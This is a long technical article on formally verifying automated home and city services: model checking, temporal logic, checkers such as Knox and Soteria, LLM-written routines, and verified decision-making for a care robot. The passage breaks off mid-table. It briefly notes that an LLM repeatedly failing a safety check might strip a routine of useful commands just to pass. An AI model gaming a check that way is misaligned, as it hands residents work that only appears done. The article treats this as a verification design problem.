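# Formal verification of AI-run home and city services

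## What a formal guarantee says about a home or city service

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that every behaviour of a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Chip makers and aerospace engineers have used it for decades because some of their mistakes are too expensive to discover after delivery. In homes and cities, the systems to verify are services, meaning functions such as heating control, door locking or traffic signalling that software runs for residents by acting on devices and infrastructure. Some of this software now consists of reasoning agents, which are programs that choose their own actions towards a goal using explicit logical rules or a large language model (LLM).

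Google's Gemini for Home, an LLM-based household assistant, is a current example. According to Gadget Hacks, a consumer technology site, Google told developers that users would be able to build "complex automations" with it in natural language. An automation rule is an instruction of the form "if this happens, do that". Samsung's *Use automations in SmartThings*, a guide to a rival home platform, gives the example of lights that come on when a motion sensor detects movement. Android Authority's *Google Home adds smarter routines for TVs, appliances, and security systems* (2026) reports that Google's automations can now operate devices including appliances, security systems, blinds and robot vacuums. In this use the LLM does its reasoning when it writes the rule, and ordinary software then follows the rule. The rule can therefore be inspected before it runs, which would not be possible if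 an agent chose each command as it went along.

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) is a survey that includes a case study of a city service, a network of traffic-monitoring cameras that reorganise to coordinate their data transmission. Researchers modelled the network as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and wrote its safety and correctness requirements in a logic that can refer to time. The case study predates LLM agents, but a city that put such an agent in charge of its signals or cameras would also have to write down a model and requirements. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an LLM agent's plans at the level of the whole task.

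### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee needs a formal model, a specification and a verifier. The formal model is a mathematical description of the service and its surroundings. In its simplest form it consists of a set of states, a list of the states in which the service may start, and a list of the possible steps from one state to another. A behaviour is any sequence of states that begins at a permitted start and follows possible steps. The specification is the precise statement of what the service must always, or must never, do. The verifier is the program or the machine-checked proof that establishes whether the model satisfies the specification. With M for the model and φ for the specification, logicians write a positive result as

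M ⊨ φ

which abbreviates "in every behaviour of this model, this property holds".

A formal guarantee is stronger than a test report because it covers every behavior of a mathematical model of the service. It applies to an actual kitchen or road junction only as far as that model is accurate. The verifier also depends on a trusted base, which consists of the software, hardware and assumptions accepted as correct without proof.

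For LLM agents, Dantas and colleagues use the same notation, π ⊨ φ, but here π is a single plan, a finite sequence of actions that the agent has produced for one task. The check applies only to that plan. Because an LLM generates its output by sampling, the same request may lead to a different plan tomorrow, which would need its own check. Dantas and colleagues also describe the whole chain as fragile because the specification may misstate the requirement, the formal model may be inaccurate, and a mechanism that blocks individual unsafe actions may still leave the task as a whole unsafe.

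Testing, by contrast, samples behaviours. If a smart kitchen runs for 1,000 test evenings without a failure, and those evenings are a fair sample of real ones, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A home could still have about one failure a year. Benchmarks for LLM agents also sample behaviours. Dantas and colleagues cite one with 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60%, and the scores cover only those cases. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that testing suffices for many engineered systems, but argue that robots which make their own decisions in safety-critical settings need something stronger. Testing does have one advantage over proof, which is that it runs the real oven with its real firmware and so doesn't rely on a model that could be wrong.

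### An oven, a fan and four states

*Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks home automations before they run. An example it gives of a life-critical requirement is that the exhaust fan must be on whenever the oven is on. Two devices that are each on or off have only four combinations, so a reader can do the program's check by hand.

| State | Oven | Fan | "If the oven is on, the fan is on" |
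|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | true |
| B | off | on | true |
| C | on | on | true |
| D | on | off | false |

The property "always, if the oven is on, the fan is on" holds as long as the kitchen never enters state D, where the oven is on and the fan is off. The kitchen starts in A, with both devices off, and each command switches one device. Switching on the fan leads to B, but switching on the oven leads straight to D, so the verifier stops and reports the path A → D as a counterexample. The kitchen can also enter D from C, where both devices are on, if somebody switches off the fan.

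The obvious repair, an automation rule that turns the fan on when the oven turns on, fails the check. The rule fires only after the oven has come on, so the kitchen goes A → D → C and is briefly in the bad state, D. A second without extraction may not matter in practice, but it violates the property, which must always hold. The rule also doesn't prevent the step from C to D, because the oven is already on and nothing triggers the rule.

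A rule that works has to remove both steps into D. The home hub, the central controller that sends commands to the devices, can do this by refusing "oven on" unless the fan is running and refusing "fan off" while the oven is on. With this rule in place, the search starts again from A, where the only step leads to B. From B the kitchen can return to A or go on to C, and from C it can only go back to B. No step leads out of these three states, so D is unreachable and the property holds in every behaviour of the model.

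That conclusion assumes that the system starts in state A and that the switches can be operated only through the hub. The model does not include a cook turning the oven on by its knob, and a fan with a seized motor still counts as "on".

### Properties and methods

The fan requirement is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen. A finite record of events, such as the path A → D, is enough to show that a service has violated it. The standard example for a junction is that crossing streams of traffic never have a green light at the same time.

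A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a pedestrian who presses the button eventually gets to cross. No finite record can refute it, because the light might still change later, so a counterexample must be an infinite behaviour in which the pedestrian never gets to cross. Specifications need both safety and liveness properties, because a hub that never lets the oven start still satisfies the fan requirement. The repaired kitchen has a milder form of this fault, since a resident who asks for the oven in state A is refused every time until someone turns on the fan. A better design would respond to the request by starting the fan and then the oven. Engineers often replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as "within 90 seconds", which turns the requirement into a safety property because a finite record can show a missed deadline.

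Temporal logic is the usual language for such statements. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"), so the kitchen requirement becomes G(oven → fan) and the pedestrian's becomes G(button → F crossing). Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single behaviours, computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching alternatives open from a state, and a probabilistic version of CTL can require that an event have at least a given probability. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" for any formula in these logics, including requirements that others would class as liveness. They evaluate each formula over a finite plan, so "eventually" means "before the plan ends".

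Model checking automatically searches every state a system can reach for a violation. The kitchen example was a search of this kind done by hand. The search either confirms that there is no violation or produces a counterexample, which is often the more useful result because it shows the designer which steps to remove. SPIN and NuSMV are well-known model checkers, and Luckcuck and colleagues report that SPIN has been used in work towards certifying pilotless aircraft.

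In theorem proving, a person builds a logical proof, usually with software help, and a program checks each step. The method can handle infinitely many states, such as every possible temperature or position, but it takes expert labour. One study in the same survey applied the prover KeYmaera to the navigation of a robotic ground vehicle, whose speed and position vary continuously.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. For example, one household rule might keep the temperature above 18 °C whenever anyone is at home, while another keeps it below 16 °C after midnight. If someone is home at one in the morning, no temperature satisfies both rules, and the solver detects the conflict. Other verification tools also use SMT solvers for much of their computation.

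A runtime monitor checks a system as it runs, instead of proving a property in advance, and reports when the system violates the property or is about to. If the program also blocks or changes the offending command, this is called runtime enforcement. A monitor needs access to the relevant events but no model of how an agent reasons. However, it checks only the behaviour taking place. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on LLM agents, but say its guarantees extend only to single steps or short horizons.

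### How fast the states multiply

Exhaustive search was easy in the kitchen because there were only four states. A system of n devices with k settings each has kⁿ states. Menezes and colleagues consider a home with 30 devices and four settings per device, which has 4³⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, states. A computer checking a billion states a second would need more than 36 years to check them all, and each additional device with four settings would multiply that time by four. Samsung's promotional page for its SmartThings home platform, *Life gets better, the more you connect*, gives a maximum of 300 devices per location. With four settings each, 300 devices would have 4³⁰⁰ states, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰.

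The number of possible event orders also grows. A routine is a sequence of device commands that a trigger starts, and several routines may run at once with their commands interleaved. Menezes and colleagues give the number of possible orders for R routines of k commands each as (Rk)!/(k!)ᴿ. Three routines of three commands can interleave in 1,680 ways, and seven routines of seven commands can interleave in about 7 × 10³⁶ ways.

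To avoid listing a large system's states one at a time, a verifier can represent a whole set of states with one formula, or drop the parts of the model that don't affect the property. The fan requirement mentions only the oven and the fan, so the verifier can drop the other 28 devices if no automation connects them to those two. If a rule switches the fan off when a window opens, the model must also include the window and whatever controls it. Simplification can also cause false alarms, because a coarser model may include behaviours that the real home cannot produce. An LLM agent presents a different difficulty. It has no short list of states to begin with, and Dantas and colleagues observe that the randomness of LLMs breaks assumptions that the classical methods rely on.

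### What suppliers promise today

Home platforms offer nothing like a formal guarantee. Google tells users of its Home app that automations are "for convenience only, not safety or security-critical use cases", and instructs them not to create any that could cause injury or harm by failing to start or stop. It disclaims responsibility for the harm or losses that failed automations cause. Google's help page for Assistant routines has nearly the same wording. The warning covers an automation that is supposed to start an exhaust fan. Google's stated reasons are that automations can depend on the internet connection, the home's Wi-Fi, and the services of both Google and the device makers. A proof about the automation rules alone would not prevent failures in any of these.

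Samsung's position is similar, though the evidence for its strongest statement is indirect. Menezes and colleagues quote a SmartThings supplement to Samsung's terms, dated February 2024, as recommending against devices "which could cause damage to or loss of any property". Samsung's general terms from January 2024 are narrower on SmartThings (Samsung, 2024). They warn that products may stop working with the platform even if they support the same standards, and they don't guarantee compatibility with other makers' products. They also limit Samsung's liability for indirect losses and for errors or connection problems, but not for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence. In *Dear SmartThings Staff*, a thread on the platform's community forum, a user quotes guidelines that tell customers not to rely on sensor data for anything that affects health, safety or security. The guidelines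 are undated and may have been superseded. SmartThings nonetheless advertises the platform as a way to care for loved ones from afar. If the guidelines still apply, they matter for verification, because nearly every model of a home assumes that the sensors are right.

### Five views on what to verify

If a supplier or a city did want to offer a guarantee, it would first have to decide what the guarantee should cover. Researchers and engineers have pursued five answers:

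- Verify the automations, with a checker such as Knox that examines rules and routines before the hub runs them and reports any combination that could break a household's requirements.
- Verify the agent's decisions, by writing its reasoning as explicit logic and proving that, given what it believes, it never chooses a forbidden action.
- Leave the agent unverified and put a small, trustworthy program between it and the devices to check each action.
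- Prove the outcome itself, as the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal would, against a world model: a mathematical description of how actions affect people, devices and the physical environment.
- Rely mainly on tests, monitoring and operating experience, and assemble them into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with proof as one kind of evidence among several.

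Supporters of formal guarantees disagree about models. A proof about outcomes needs an accurate model of people and buildings, while a check on single actions needs a much simpler model but covers less. They also disagree about specifications, because someone has to translate "keep my father safe at home" into formulas, and a verifier can prove that a system satisfies a formula even when the formula is wrong. It is also unclear who could certify the result for a home that changes whenever its owner adds a device, and whether the householder, the supplier or the city would pay for the certification.

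## Proving home automations safe before they are installed

Many home automations are short programs stored on a hub, such as a rule that closes a water valve or a routine that locks the doors at night. Because each program is written before it runs and gives the same commands every time, a checker can test a new one together with those already stored and reject it before it controls anything. Residents, app developers and LLMs all produce the same kind of text, so the check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how.

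The alternative is for people to inspect the rules themselves, which they do badly. *Systematically Ensuring the Confidence of Real-Time Home Automation IoT Systems* (Bu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which 90 volunteers were given a room with about 20 devices and a similar number of rules, and asked whether it could violate each of three requirements. Half were computer science students and researchers, and the other half included students of other subjects, high-school students and housewives. Between 6 and 14 people in each group of 45 found each conflict, and only four of the 90 found and repaired all three. Training in computer science didn't help, as that group found 25 conflicts in total and the other group found 33. MenShen, the paper's checker, took less than four seconds per conflict.

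### Extracting a model from app code

*SOTERIA* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes a checker for apps on Samsung's SmartThings platform. SmartThings apps were then written in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language, so the checker first had to translate their code into a formal model.

Soteria first translates the app into a simplified form that lists the devices it may use, the events it responds to and the procedures each event starts. It then uses this form to build a set of states, each a combination of device readings. Numerical readings make this difficult because a thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels already give 4,500 combinations. To reduce the number of states, Soteria traces backwards through the code to find which values the app can set. If the app only ever sets the thermostat to 68°F, the model needs only two thermostat states, "68" and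 "anything else".

Soteria then works out the model's transitions. It follows every path through the code that an event can start and labels each resulting change of state with the conditions for taking that path, such as power use above a threshold. Finally, the model checker NuSMV tests the model against properties written in temporal logic. In one of the paper's examples, the property is that the alarm always sounds when there is smoke. The extracted model shows that a bug in the app stops the siren moments after it starts.

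Celik and colleagues wrote 35 properties. Five were general, such as that one event must not trigger contradictory commands to a device, and 30 concerned particular devices, such as that the door must be locked whenever the user is out. They checked 65 apps collected in late 2017, 35 from Samsung's official repository and 30 from its community forum. They report that nine apps, all from the forum, violated ten properties, but their list shows ten violations of eight different properties. They attribute the absence of violations in the official apps to Samsung's manual review, which took a couple of months per app.

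Official apps did fail in combination. Among 28 groups of apps that a household might plausibly install together, three groups containing 17 apps produced 11 further violations. In the paper's example, three apps, none of them faulty on its own, together lock the front door during a fire. Smoke makes the first app switch on a light. The second treats the light as a sign that somebody is home and changes the house to "home" mode, and the third responds to that mode by locking the door.

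Some of the violations were intentional. When Celik and colleagues asked about the flagged apps on the SmartThings forum, one user said he wanted his flood sensor to sound when there was no water, to remind him to water his Christmas tree. The checker had correctly detected that the app violated the property, but the property didn't suit that household.

Samsung has since retired the Groovy apps, so these counts describe a platform that no longer exists in that form. The change also made part of Soteria's work unnecessary. Menezes and colleagues note that routines on platforms such as Alexa and Google Home need very little translation because they have no conditions or branches.

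### Delays, slow temperatures and adjustable settings

Soteria's model does not represent time. If one app unlocks the door when a resident arrives and another locks it x minutes after it closes, the model shows only that the door ends up locked. Whether the home is safe depends on x, which the resident chooses.

Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal handled this case in *Protecting Smart Homes from Unintended Application Actions* with PSA, a checker that models apps as timed automata and can leave quantities such as x unknown. PSA then computes the values of x for which no violation occurs, and a supplier can give these to the household as safe settings. PSA found 640 violations in 86 SmartThings apps, and the right settings would avoid 23% of them. Most of the 640 were conflicts between two apps over a device or a quantity such as temperature. In one, an energy-saving app stopped a ventilation fan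 while the carbon dioxide level was still high.

To measure the benefit, Kashaf and colleagues built two simpler checkers, one of which imitated Soteria. Both missed all 19 violations that involved deadlines, blocked actions or unsafe sequences. On conflicts over a device, the checker that did not imitate Soteria had a false-positive rate of 35%, while PSA had no false positives. The paper's figure of 35% fewer false positives comes from this comparison. Because both checkers were the researchers' own approximations of earlier tools, the results are better evidence that clocks matter than that PSA beats any particular product. Clocks also slow checking down. Checking time grew exponentially with the number of apps, and the timing experiments stopped at eight apps per home.

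Delays can also put commands in the wrong order. *TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) describes a resident who comes home and leaves again within ten minutes. A delayed command triggered by the arrival then switches on a curling iron in the empty home. Some delays come from the platform rather than the rule. IFTTT, a service that connects devices and apps from different makers, usually takes one to two minutes to carry out an action after its trigger and can take up to 15.

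Yu and Liu also separated quantities that change at once, such as the state of a switch, from those that change slowly. Suppose one rule turns on the heater below 10°C, another opens the window above 20°C and a third turns the heater off above 26°C. If a model lets the temperature jump straight past 26°C, the second and third rules trigger together and the heater goes off. In a real room, the temperature reaches 20°C first, the window opens and cold air comes in, so the room may never reach 26°C and the heater may stay on indefinitely. Yu and Liu identified nine such types of fault, reproduced them on two commercial platforms, and reported 533 violations among 1,108 apps from SmartThings and IFTTT. TAPInspector also checks liveness properties, for example that video of a break-in eventually reaches the cloud.

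MenShen goes further by giving slowly changing quantities explicit rates of change. Its formal model is a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which quantities rise or fall continuously between steps. Bu and colleagues give the example of a home where carbon monoxide must stay below 200 parts per million (ppm). One rule sounds an alarm at 195 ppm, and a second starts a fan when the alarm sounds. If the gas rises by 1 ppm a second and the two rules together take six seconds to act, the level reaches 201 ppm.

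A counterexample like this is little use to someone who only wants a safe house, so MenShen also proposes a repair. It replaces the number 195 with an unknown threshold t and calculates which values of t would have avoided the violation. With the rates just given, t + 6 must not exceed 200, so the alarm should sound at 194 ppm or lower. MenShen then checks the whole system again, since a new threshold can change which rules fire later. In the largest case, with 46 devices and 65 rules, it found the violation in about one second and a repair in another 7.5 seconds, after discarding the parts of the home irrelevant to the requirement. Without that step, the repair took 1,209 seconds. MenShen searches only a limited number of steps, ten in these experiments, so it can miss violations that occur later.

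Changing a number can't repair a home that lacks a necessary rule. *TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looks for missing rules and conditions by checking the opposite of the required property. Suppose the heater must be off when nobody is home, and the checker has found a violation. TAPFixer then has the checker try to prove that the heater is on when nobody is home. Any counterexample is a behaviour in which the heater is off in an empty house, which gives a clue to the repair. The existing rules may allow no such behaviour, so TAPFixer first loosens the model to allow more behaviours and then discards those that couldn't really happen. For the heater, it adds a rule that switches the heater off when the resident leaves, and a condition that stops another rule from switching it on in an empty home. Across 1,177 rules and 53 properties, TAPFixer repaired 86.65% of the faults it found.

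### How Knox checks a single routine

Several routines can mix their commands in many orders, and more accurate models of time and temperature don't reduce that number. Knox, from July 2026, mainly addresses this problem. It doesn't model time or physical quantities that change by themselves, and it assumes that the hub and devices don't fail. In exchange, it covers every order of commands and every initial state of the devices.

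Households write their requirements in a small language called Safron. The simplest requirement compares the state of one device with a value, as in "thermostat > 60". Households can combine these comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", and with counting phrases, so a household with weak water pressure can require that at most two of three sprinklers be on. A Safron requirement applies at every moment and cannot mention time, so it can't express PSA's requirement that a door lock within five minutes, or any liveness property.

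Knox first uses an SMT solver to check that the requirements don't contradict each other, since no routine could be safe if they did. This adds little work, because the household has to repeat the check only when the requirements change.

It is harder to check whether a routine can break a requirement partway through. Menezes and colleagues prove that doing this exactly is NP-hard even for one routine, so no known method is fast in every case. Knox therefore uses an approximation that tends to flag safe routines rather than miss unsafe ones.

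In one example, a home has an outdoor camera, a porch light and a floodlight. At least one of the lights must be on whenever the camera is on. At 8 p.m., one routine switches on the camera, locks the door and switches on the porch light. A second routine switches off the porch light at 1 a.m., and a third switches off the floodlight after ten minutes without motion. On a night without motion, the camera therefore films in the dark from 1 a.m.

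Knox examines the points between commands, which Menezes and colleagues call cuts. At each cut it records what the routine has set so far. It takes every other device to be in whichever state is worst for the requirement, because the home may have been in any state when the routine began. For the evening routine, the method gives the following results:

| Cut | Camera | Porch light | Floodlight | Requirement |
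|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "camera on" | on | unknown, taken as off | unknown, taken as off | violated |
| After "lock door" | on | unknown, taken as off | unknown, taken as off | violated |
| After "porch light on" | on | on | unknown, taken as off | satisfied |

The routine fails because the camera starts before the porch light turns on. Turning on the light first would fix it, provided the home is in a safe state when the routine starts, as the faster versions of Knox assume.

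The 1 a.m. routine also fails when checked on its own. After "porch light off", the camera may be on while the floodlight is off. To pass, the routine would have to switch off the camera or switch on the floodlight before turning off the porch light. The same applies to the floodlight routine. In effect, Knox requires each routine to include its own safeguards rather than rely on what an earlier routine did. A routine that starts the oven, for example, would first have to start the exhaust fan.

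The worst state is easy to find in this example. "If the camera is on, a light is on" means the same as "the camera is off, or the porch light is on, or the floodlight is on", so the worst case is when the camera is on and both lights are off. For longer requirements, Knox works down from the top of the formula. It keeps the worst value the same when it passes through "and", "or" or "at least", and flips it when it passes through "not" or "at most". Menezes and colleagues prove that a given value of any one part can push the requirement only towards being satisfied or only towards being violated. Knox can therefore choose the worst value for each part separately, without trying combinations, and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

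### Three routines at once

A slightly larger version of the camera home shows what happens when routines overlap. Add a path light, and require that at least one of the three lights be on whenever the camera is. Three routines each switch two lights on and then one off:

| Routine | First command | Second command | Third command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | porch light on | floodlight on | path light off |
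| B | floodlight on | path light on | porch light off |
| C | path light on | porch light on | floodlight off |

Each routine is safe alone because it finishes with two lights on. Any two are also safe together because both leave the same light on: the floodlight for A and B, the path light for B and C, and the porch light for A and C. If all three run at once, though, the six "on" commands may come before the three "off" commands and leave the camera in darkness, a failure that a checker cannot detect if it only tests routines in pairs.

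Of the 1,680 possible orders of these nine commands, 540 have all the "off" commands at the end. Knox tracks only how far each routine has got instead of listing the orders. A routine with three commands can be before the first command or after any of the three, so three routines have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combined positions, or cuts. Seven routines of seven commands have about 7 × 10³⁶ possible orders but only 8⁷, or roughly 2.1 million, cuts.

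At a combined cut, a device may have received different commands from different routines. Knox marks such a device as disputed, without working out which command came last, and assigns it the worst state, as it does for a device that no routine has touched. When A, B and C have all finished, each of the three lights is disputed, so Knox treats them all as off and reports a violation.

This also shows why Knox misses no violations within its model. Whatever order the commands run in, each routine has reached some point at any given moment, and Knox has checked the cut corresponding to those points. If all the routines that touched a device agree on its state, Knox uses that state, which must be the real one. For any other device, Knox uses the worst state for the requirement, so the real state can be no worse. A requirement that holds at the cut must therefore hold in the home at that moment.

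Knox can raise false alarms because the worst case it assumes may be impossible. Suppose one routine switches the porch light off and then the floodlight on, while another switches the floodlight off and then the porch light on. When both have finished, they disagree about both lights, so Knox assumes both are off. But the last command to run must have switched a light on, so at least one is lit. Both lights may be off briefly before a routine's second command, and the check on single routines correctly catches that. A requirement that mentions the same device twice can cause a similar error, because Knox may assume the device is in two incompatible states at once. Menezes and colleagues prove that false alarms cannot occur for a single routine if the requirement mentions each device only once.

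Menezes and colleagues measured how often Knox makes false reports by comparing it with an exhaustive search on sets of two or three routines with two or three commands each. Between 1.1% and 3.9% of its reports were false, and it missed no violations. These were small cases with randomly generated requirements, so the result is weak evidence of the rate in a house with dozens of routines. The exhaustive search was too slow to run on larger sets.

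Knox has been tested more widely for speed. In a simulated home with 20 devices, its basic version was up to 3,102 times faster than exhaustive search on three routines of three commands. The number of cuts still grows exponentially, and 20 routines of three commands would have about 1.1 trillion, so much of the speed in larger homes comes from two shortcuts. One skips a cut if the last command could only have helped meet the requirement. The other keeps a list of the conditions that still support the requirement and stops as soon as the list is empty. On seven routines of seven commands, the shortcuts made Knox up to 4,717 times faster than its basic version.

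Menezes and colleagues also compared Knox with TapChecker, an earlier tool that looks for conflicts between pairs of rules. On 500 routines from TapChecker's test data, Knox took about a quarter of a second and TapChecker took 69 seconds. Even when they extended TapChecker to look for conflicts among three routines, it missed up to 12.2% of the violations in a set designed to contain such conflicts. Kashaf and colleagues also searched for conflicting actions only in pairs of apps, so the 86 apps they checked may contain more than the 640 violations they found.

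### Searching for violations without covering every state

A developer could also accept incomplete coverage and use fuzzing, a form of testing in which a program generates many unusual inputs and looks for failures. For a home, the inputs would be sequences of events such as arrivals, smoke and temperature changes. Like other forms of testing, fuzzing can run the automations on the real platform, or a close imitation of it, without a formal model. Any violation it finds has actually happened, whereas a checker like Knox may report one that cannot happen. Fuzzing also remains more useful as the home grows, because a fuzzer run for an hour on 30 apps returns whatever it has found, while a search that grows exponentially may return nothing in that time.

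Developers of formal checkers already use simple simulations to test their tools. To find out whether PSA, one such checker, missed violations, Kashaf and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of apps. For pairs that PSA had passed, they generated 50 random sequences of ten events each and ran them on the apps in a virtual SmartThings home. They found no missed violations but acknowledge that the test was far from exhaustive.

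In the three-light home, whether a fuzzer finds the fault depends on the inputs it tries. Suppose each routine takes three seconds and starts at a random moment of the day, independently of the others. The chance that all three start within the same three seconds is about four in a billion, so a fuzzer that imitated ordinary days would probably never trigger the fault. But home routines often share a trigger. If motion at the gate starts all three, they overlap every time, and the fault could appear in the first week. A well-designed fuzzer would force routines to overlap and would probably find this fault quickly, but it could not show that no other fault remained.

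This tradeoff is reasonable for a porch light. For a gas valve or an oven, a supplier would want exhaustive coverage of the rules that affect the dangerous device, which are usually few enough for a checker like Knox to handle. Fuzzing is more useful for testing what Knox leaves out, including delays, failures and quirks of the platform. The two methods can also work together, since a supplier can replay on the platform a violation that Knox reports to see if it is real.

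### Rules from an LLM, and actions without a rule

The same checker can test automations written by an LLM without any changes. The LLM turns a request such as "make the house secure at night" into a routine, and the checker tests it together with the routines already on the hub. If the test fails, Knox identifies the violated requirement and the commands responsible, which the LLM can use to revise the routine. Safety doesn't depend on trusting the LLM, because its routine has no effect until it passes. The study by Bu and colleagues suggests that this protects residents better than asking them to read and approve the routine.

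A routine that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so an LLM that keeps failing the check in such a loop may end up deleting the commands that made the routine useful. A human author is less likely to do this. Checking liveness properties, as TAPInspector does, would expose the problem, but Safron cannot express them, so a loop built around Knox would need a separate test that the routine does what the resident asked. The evaluations described here used apps from public markets, rules that users had shared, office installations and randomly generated routines, so they don't show how often an LLM's rules would fail the check or how many attempts the LLM would need to pass it.

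The guarantee can hold even if an LLM agent makes some decisions while the home is running. Knox allows any stored routine to start at any time and for any reason, so an agent that only decides when to start routines that have already passed cannot cause a violation that Knox has ruled out. It can still make bad choices, such as using an approved routine to unlock the door at 3 a.m., unless a requirement forbids them.

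When an agent improvises, there is no stored rule to check beforehand. If a resident says "it's stuffy in here", for example, the agent might open a window, switch off an alarm and start a fan with commands it has just made up. A checker could represent the agent as a routine that may send any command at any moment, but it would then report that nearly every requirement can fail, because such a routine can do things like start the oven with the fan off. For a useful result, the model has to include some limit on what the agent will do. That limit must come either from the way the agent makes its decisions or from something that checks its commands before they reach the devices.

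## Verifying how an agent decides

Even when an agent improvises its commands, it may choose them with a program that a verifier can examine. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that this decision-making is the right thing to verify. An engineer can prove that a robot never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad, and that it always tries to reach its goals given what it believes. But nobody can prove what a home will be like after the robot acts in it, because no model of the real world is exact.

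The argument relies on a common design that separates the decision-making agent from the control system. In a care robot, the agent might decide to go to the living room, while the control system steers around the chairs. The control system handles continuously varying positions and speeds, so it has infinitely many possible behaviours. The agent works mostly with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery has fallen below a threshold, and chooses from a limited set of plans. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose exhaustive verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control system, and real-world tests for the hardware.

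Aircraft certifiers usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and they don't examine the pilot's intentions. If a software agent replaces the pilot, an engineer can check this assumption. The proof also helps after an accident, because it rules out that the agent knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) replace the usual safety requirement, G ¬bad ("at every moment, nothing bad is happening"), with G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". A verifier can check the second formula by examining only the agent. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the paraphrase is a weaker requirement than the formula. An agent with no information about whether there is a gas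 leak satisfies the paraphrase but violates the formula, so a supplier would have to specify which of the two it had proved.

Either way, the guarantee covers the agent's decisions, not their effects. If the sensor on a fridge door is stuck at "closed", a robot can satisfy every requirement about open fridges and still leave the door open while the food spoils. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit and treat the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as a separate problem.

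### Running the agent through every combination of beliefs

The method needs an agent whose beliefs are explicit. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, beliefs are stored statements about the world, which may be false. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also writes plans, which tell the agent what to do when it has a certain goal and holds certain beliefs. In the notation that Fisher and colleagues use, a plan for a care robot could look like this:

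```
Goal(alert_resident) : Belief(fridge_open), Belief(resident_home)
    <- Goal(go_to_living_room),
       Action(say_fridge_open),
       +Belief(resident_alerted)
```

If the robot has the goal of alerting the resident, and believes that the fridge is open and the resident is home, it adopts the goal of reaching the living room. Once there, it speaks and then records the belief that it has alerted the resident. The control system carries out the movement and the speech.

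A requirement for this robot is:

G(B fridge_open → F I alert_resident)

Here "I" means "the agent intends to", so the formula reads "always, if the robot believes the fridge door has been left open, it eventually intends to alert the resident". A violation is an endless run in which the robot believes the door is open and never forms the intention.

To look for such a run, Fisher and colleagues use a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). They first work out from the agent's program which perceptions can reach it, such as "fridge open" or "doorbell ringing". A small stand-in for the environment then supplies or withholds each perception at random. At each random choice, AJPF follows one branch and then backtracks to follow the other, whereas a test run would follow only one. It compares each run with a description of the runs that would break the requirement, and returns any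 match as a counterexample.

Because this covers every combination of perceptions, the result doesn't depend on how the world behaves, but the search is large. Ten yes-or-no perceptions have 1,024 combinations each time the agent looks around, and more than a billion sequences over three looks, although many of these leave the agent in the same state. AJPF is also slow because it executes the agent's real code instead of a simplified model. Fisher and Dennis say in *Verifiable Autonomy* that its checks take minutes or hours, compared with seconds for SPIN or NuSMV. Executing the real code does mean that nobody has to translate the program into a model and risk a mistake.

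Most of the published examples come from outside the home. Fisher and colleagues proved that if a satellite believes it has left its set path, it eventually intends to return, which is a requirement with the same form as the fridge one. Their failed attempts at a related proof exposed several bugs. In one, the satellite tried to move to two places at once because it received a message ordering it elsewhere while it was correcting its course. Fisher and Dennis checked an agent for a pilotless aircraft, which has 36 plans, against a few of the official Rules of the Air. Two of those rules can conflict, since one requires an aircraft to turn right to avoid a head-on collision and another requires it to make all turns to the left near an aerodrome.

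Engineers can add assumptions to draw conclusions about the world from a proof about an agent's decisions. Suppose a search robot may leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The model checker can prove that the robot obeys this rule. If the engineers also assume that its sensors detect every survivor, they can conclude that the robot leaves only when it has found someone or the area is actually empty. Dennis and colleagues regard this as an advantage over modelling the whole environment, where similar assumptions are implicit in the model and even its builders may not notice them.

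### The care robot in the Robot House

The University of Hertfordshire's Robot House is a three-bedroom suburban house near Hatfield with more than 50 sensors that detect things like an open fridge door or a person on the sofa. Its robots include the Care-O-bot, a commercially available machine with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. Researchers verified the 31 default behaviours that determine what the Care-O-bot does. Each behaviour consists of a list of conditions and a list of steps. These rules are simpler than a full BDI program, but the researchers checked the robot's decisions in the same way, leaving out navigation and movement.

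Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, rewrote the rules in Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and robots, and automatically translated the result for the model checker SPIN. Their model included a resident who could go to the kitchen or living room, watch television, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. They proved that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen or the sofa when told to, and offers to watch television with a resident who has sat down in front of it. They also proved that at 5 p.m. the robot comes to believe that the resident's medicine is due, which is weaker than the original requirement that the robot should remind the resident.

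In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues then modelled the same rules by hand for the model checker NuSMV. They added priorities and interruptions, which the earlier model had left out. The robot runs the highest-priority behaviour whose conditions hold, and some behaviours stop partway through if a more important one becomes possible. They also removed the resident from the model and let the sensor values change arbitrarily at any moment.

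| | Webster and colleagues | Dixon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
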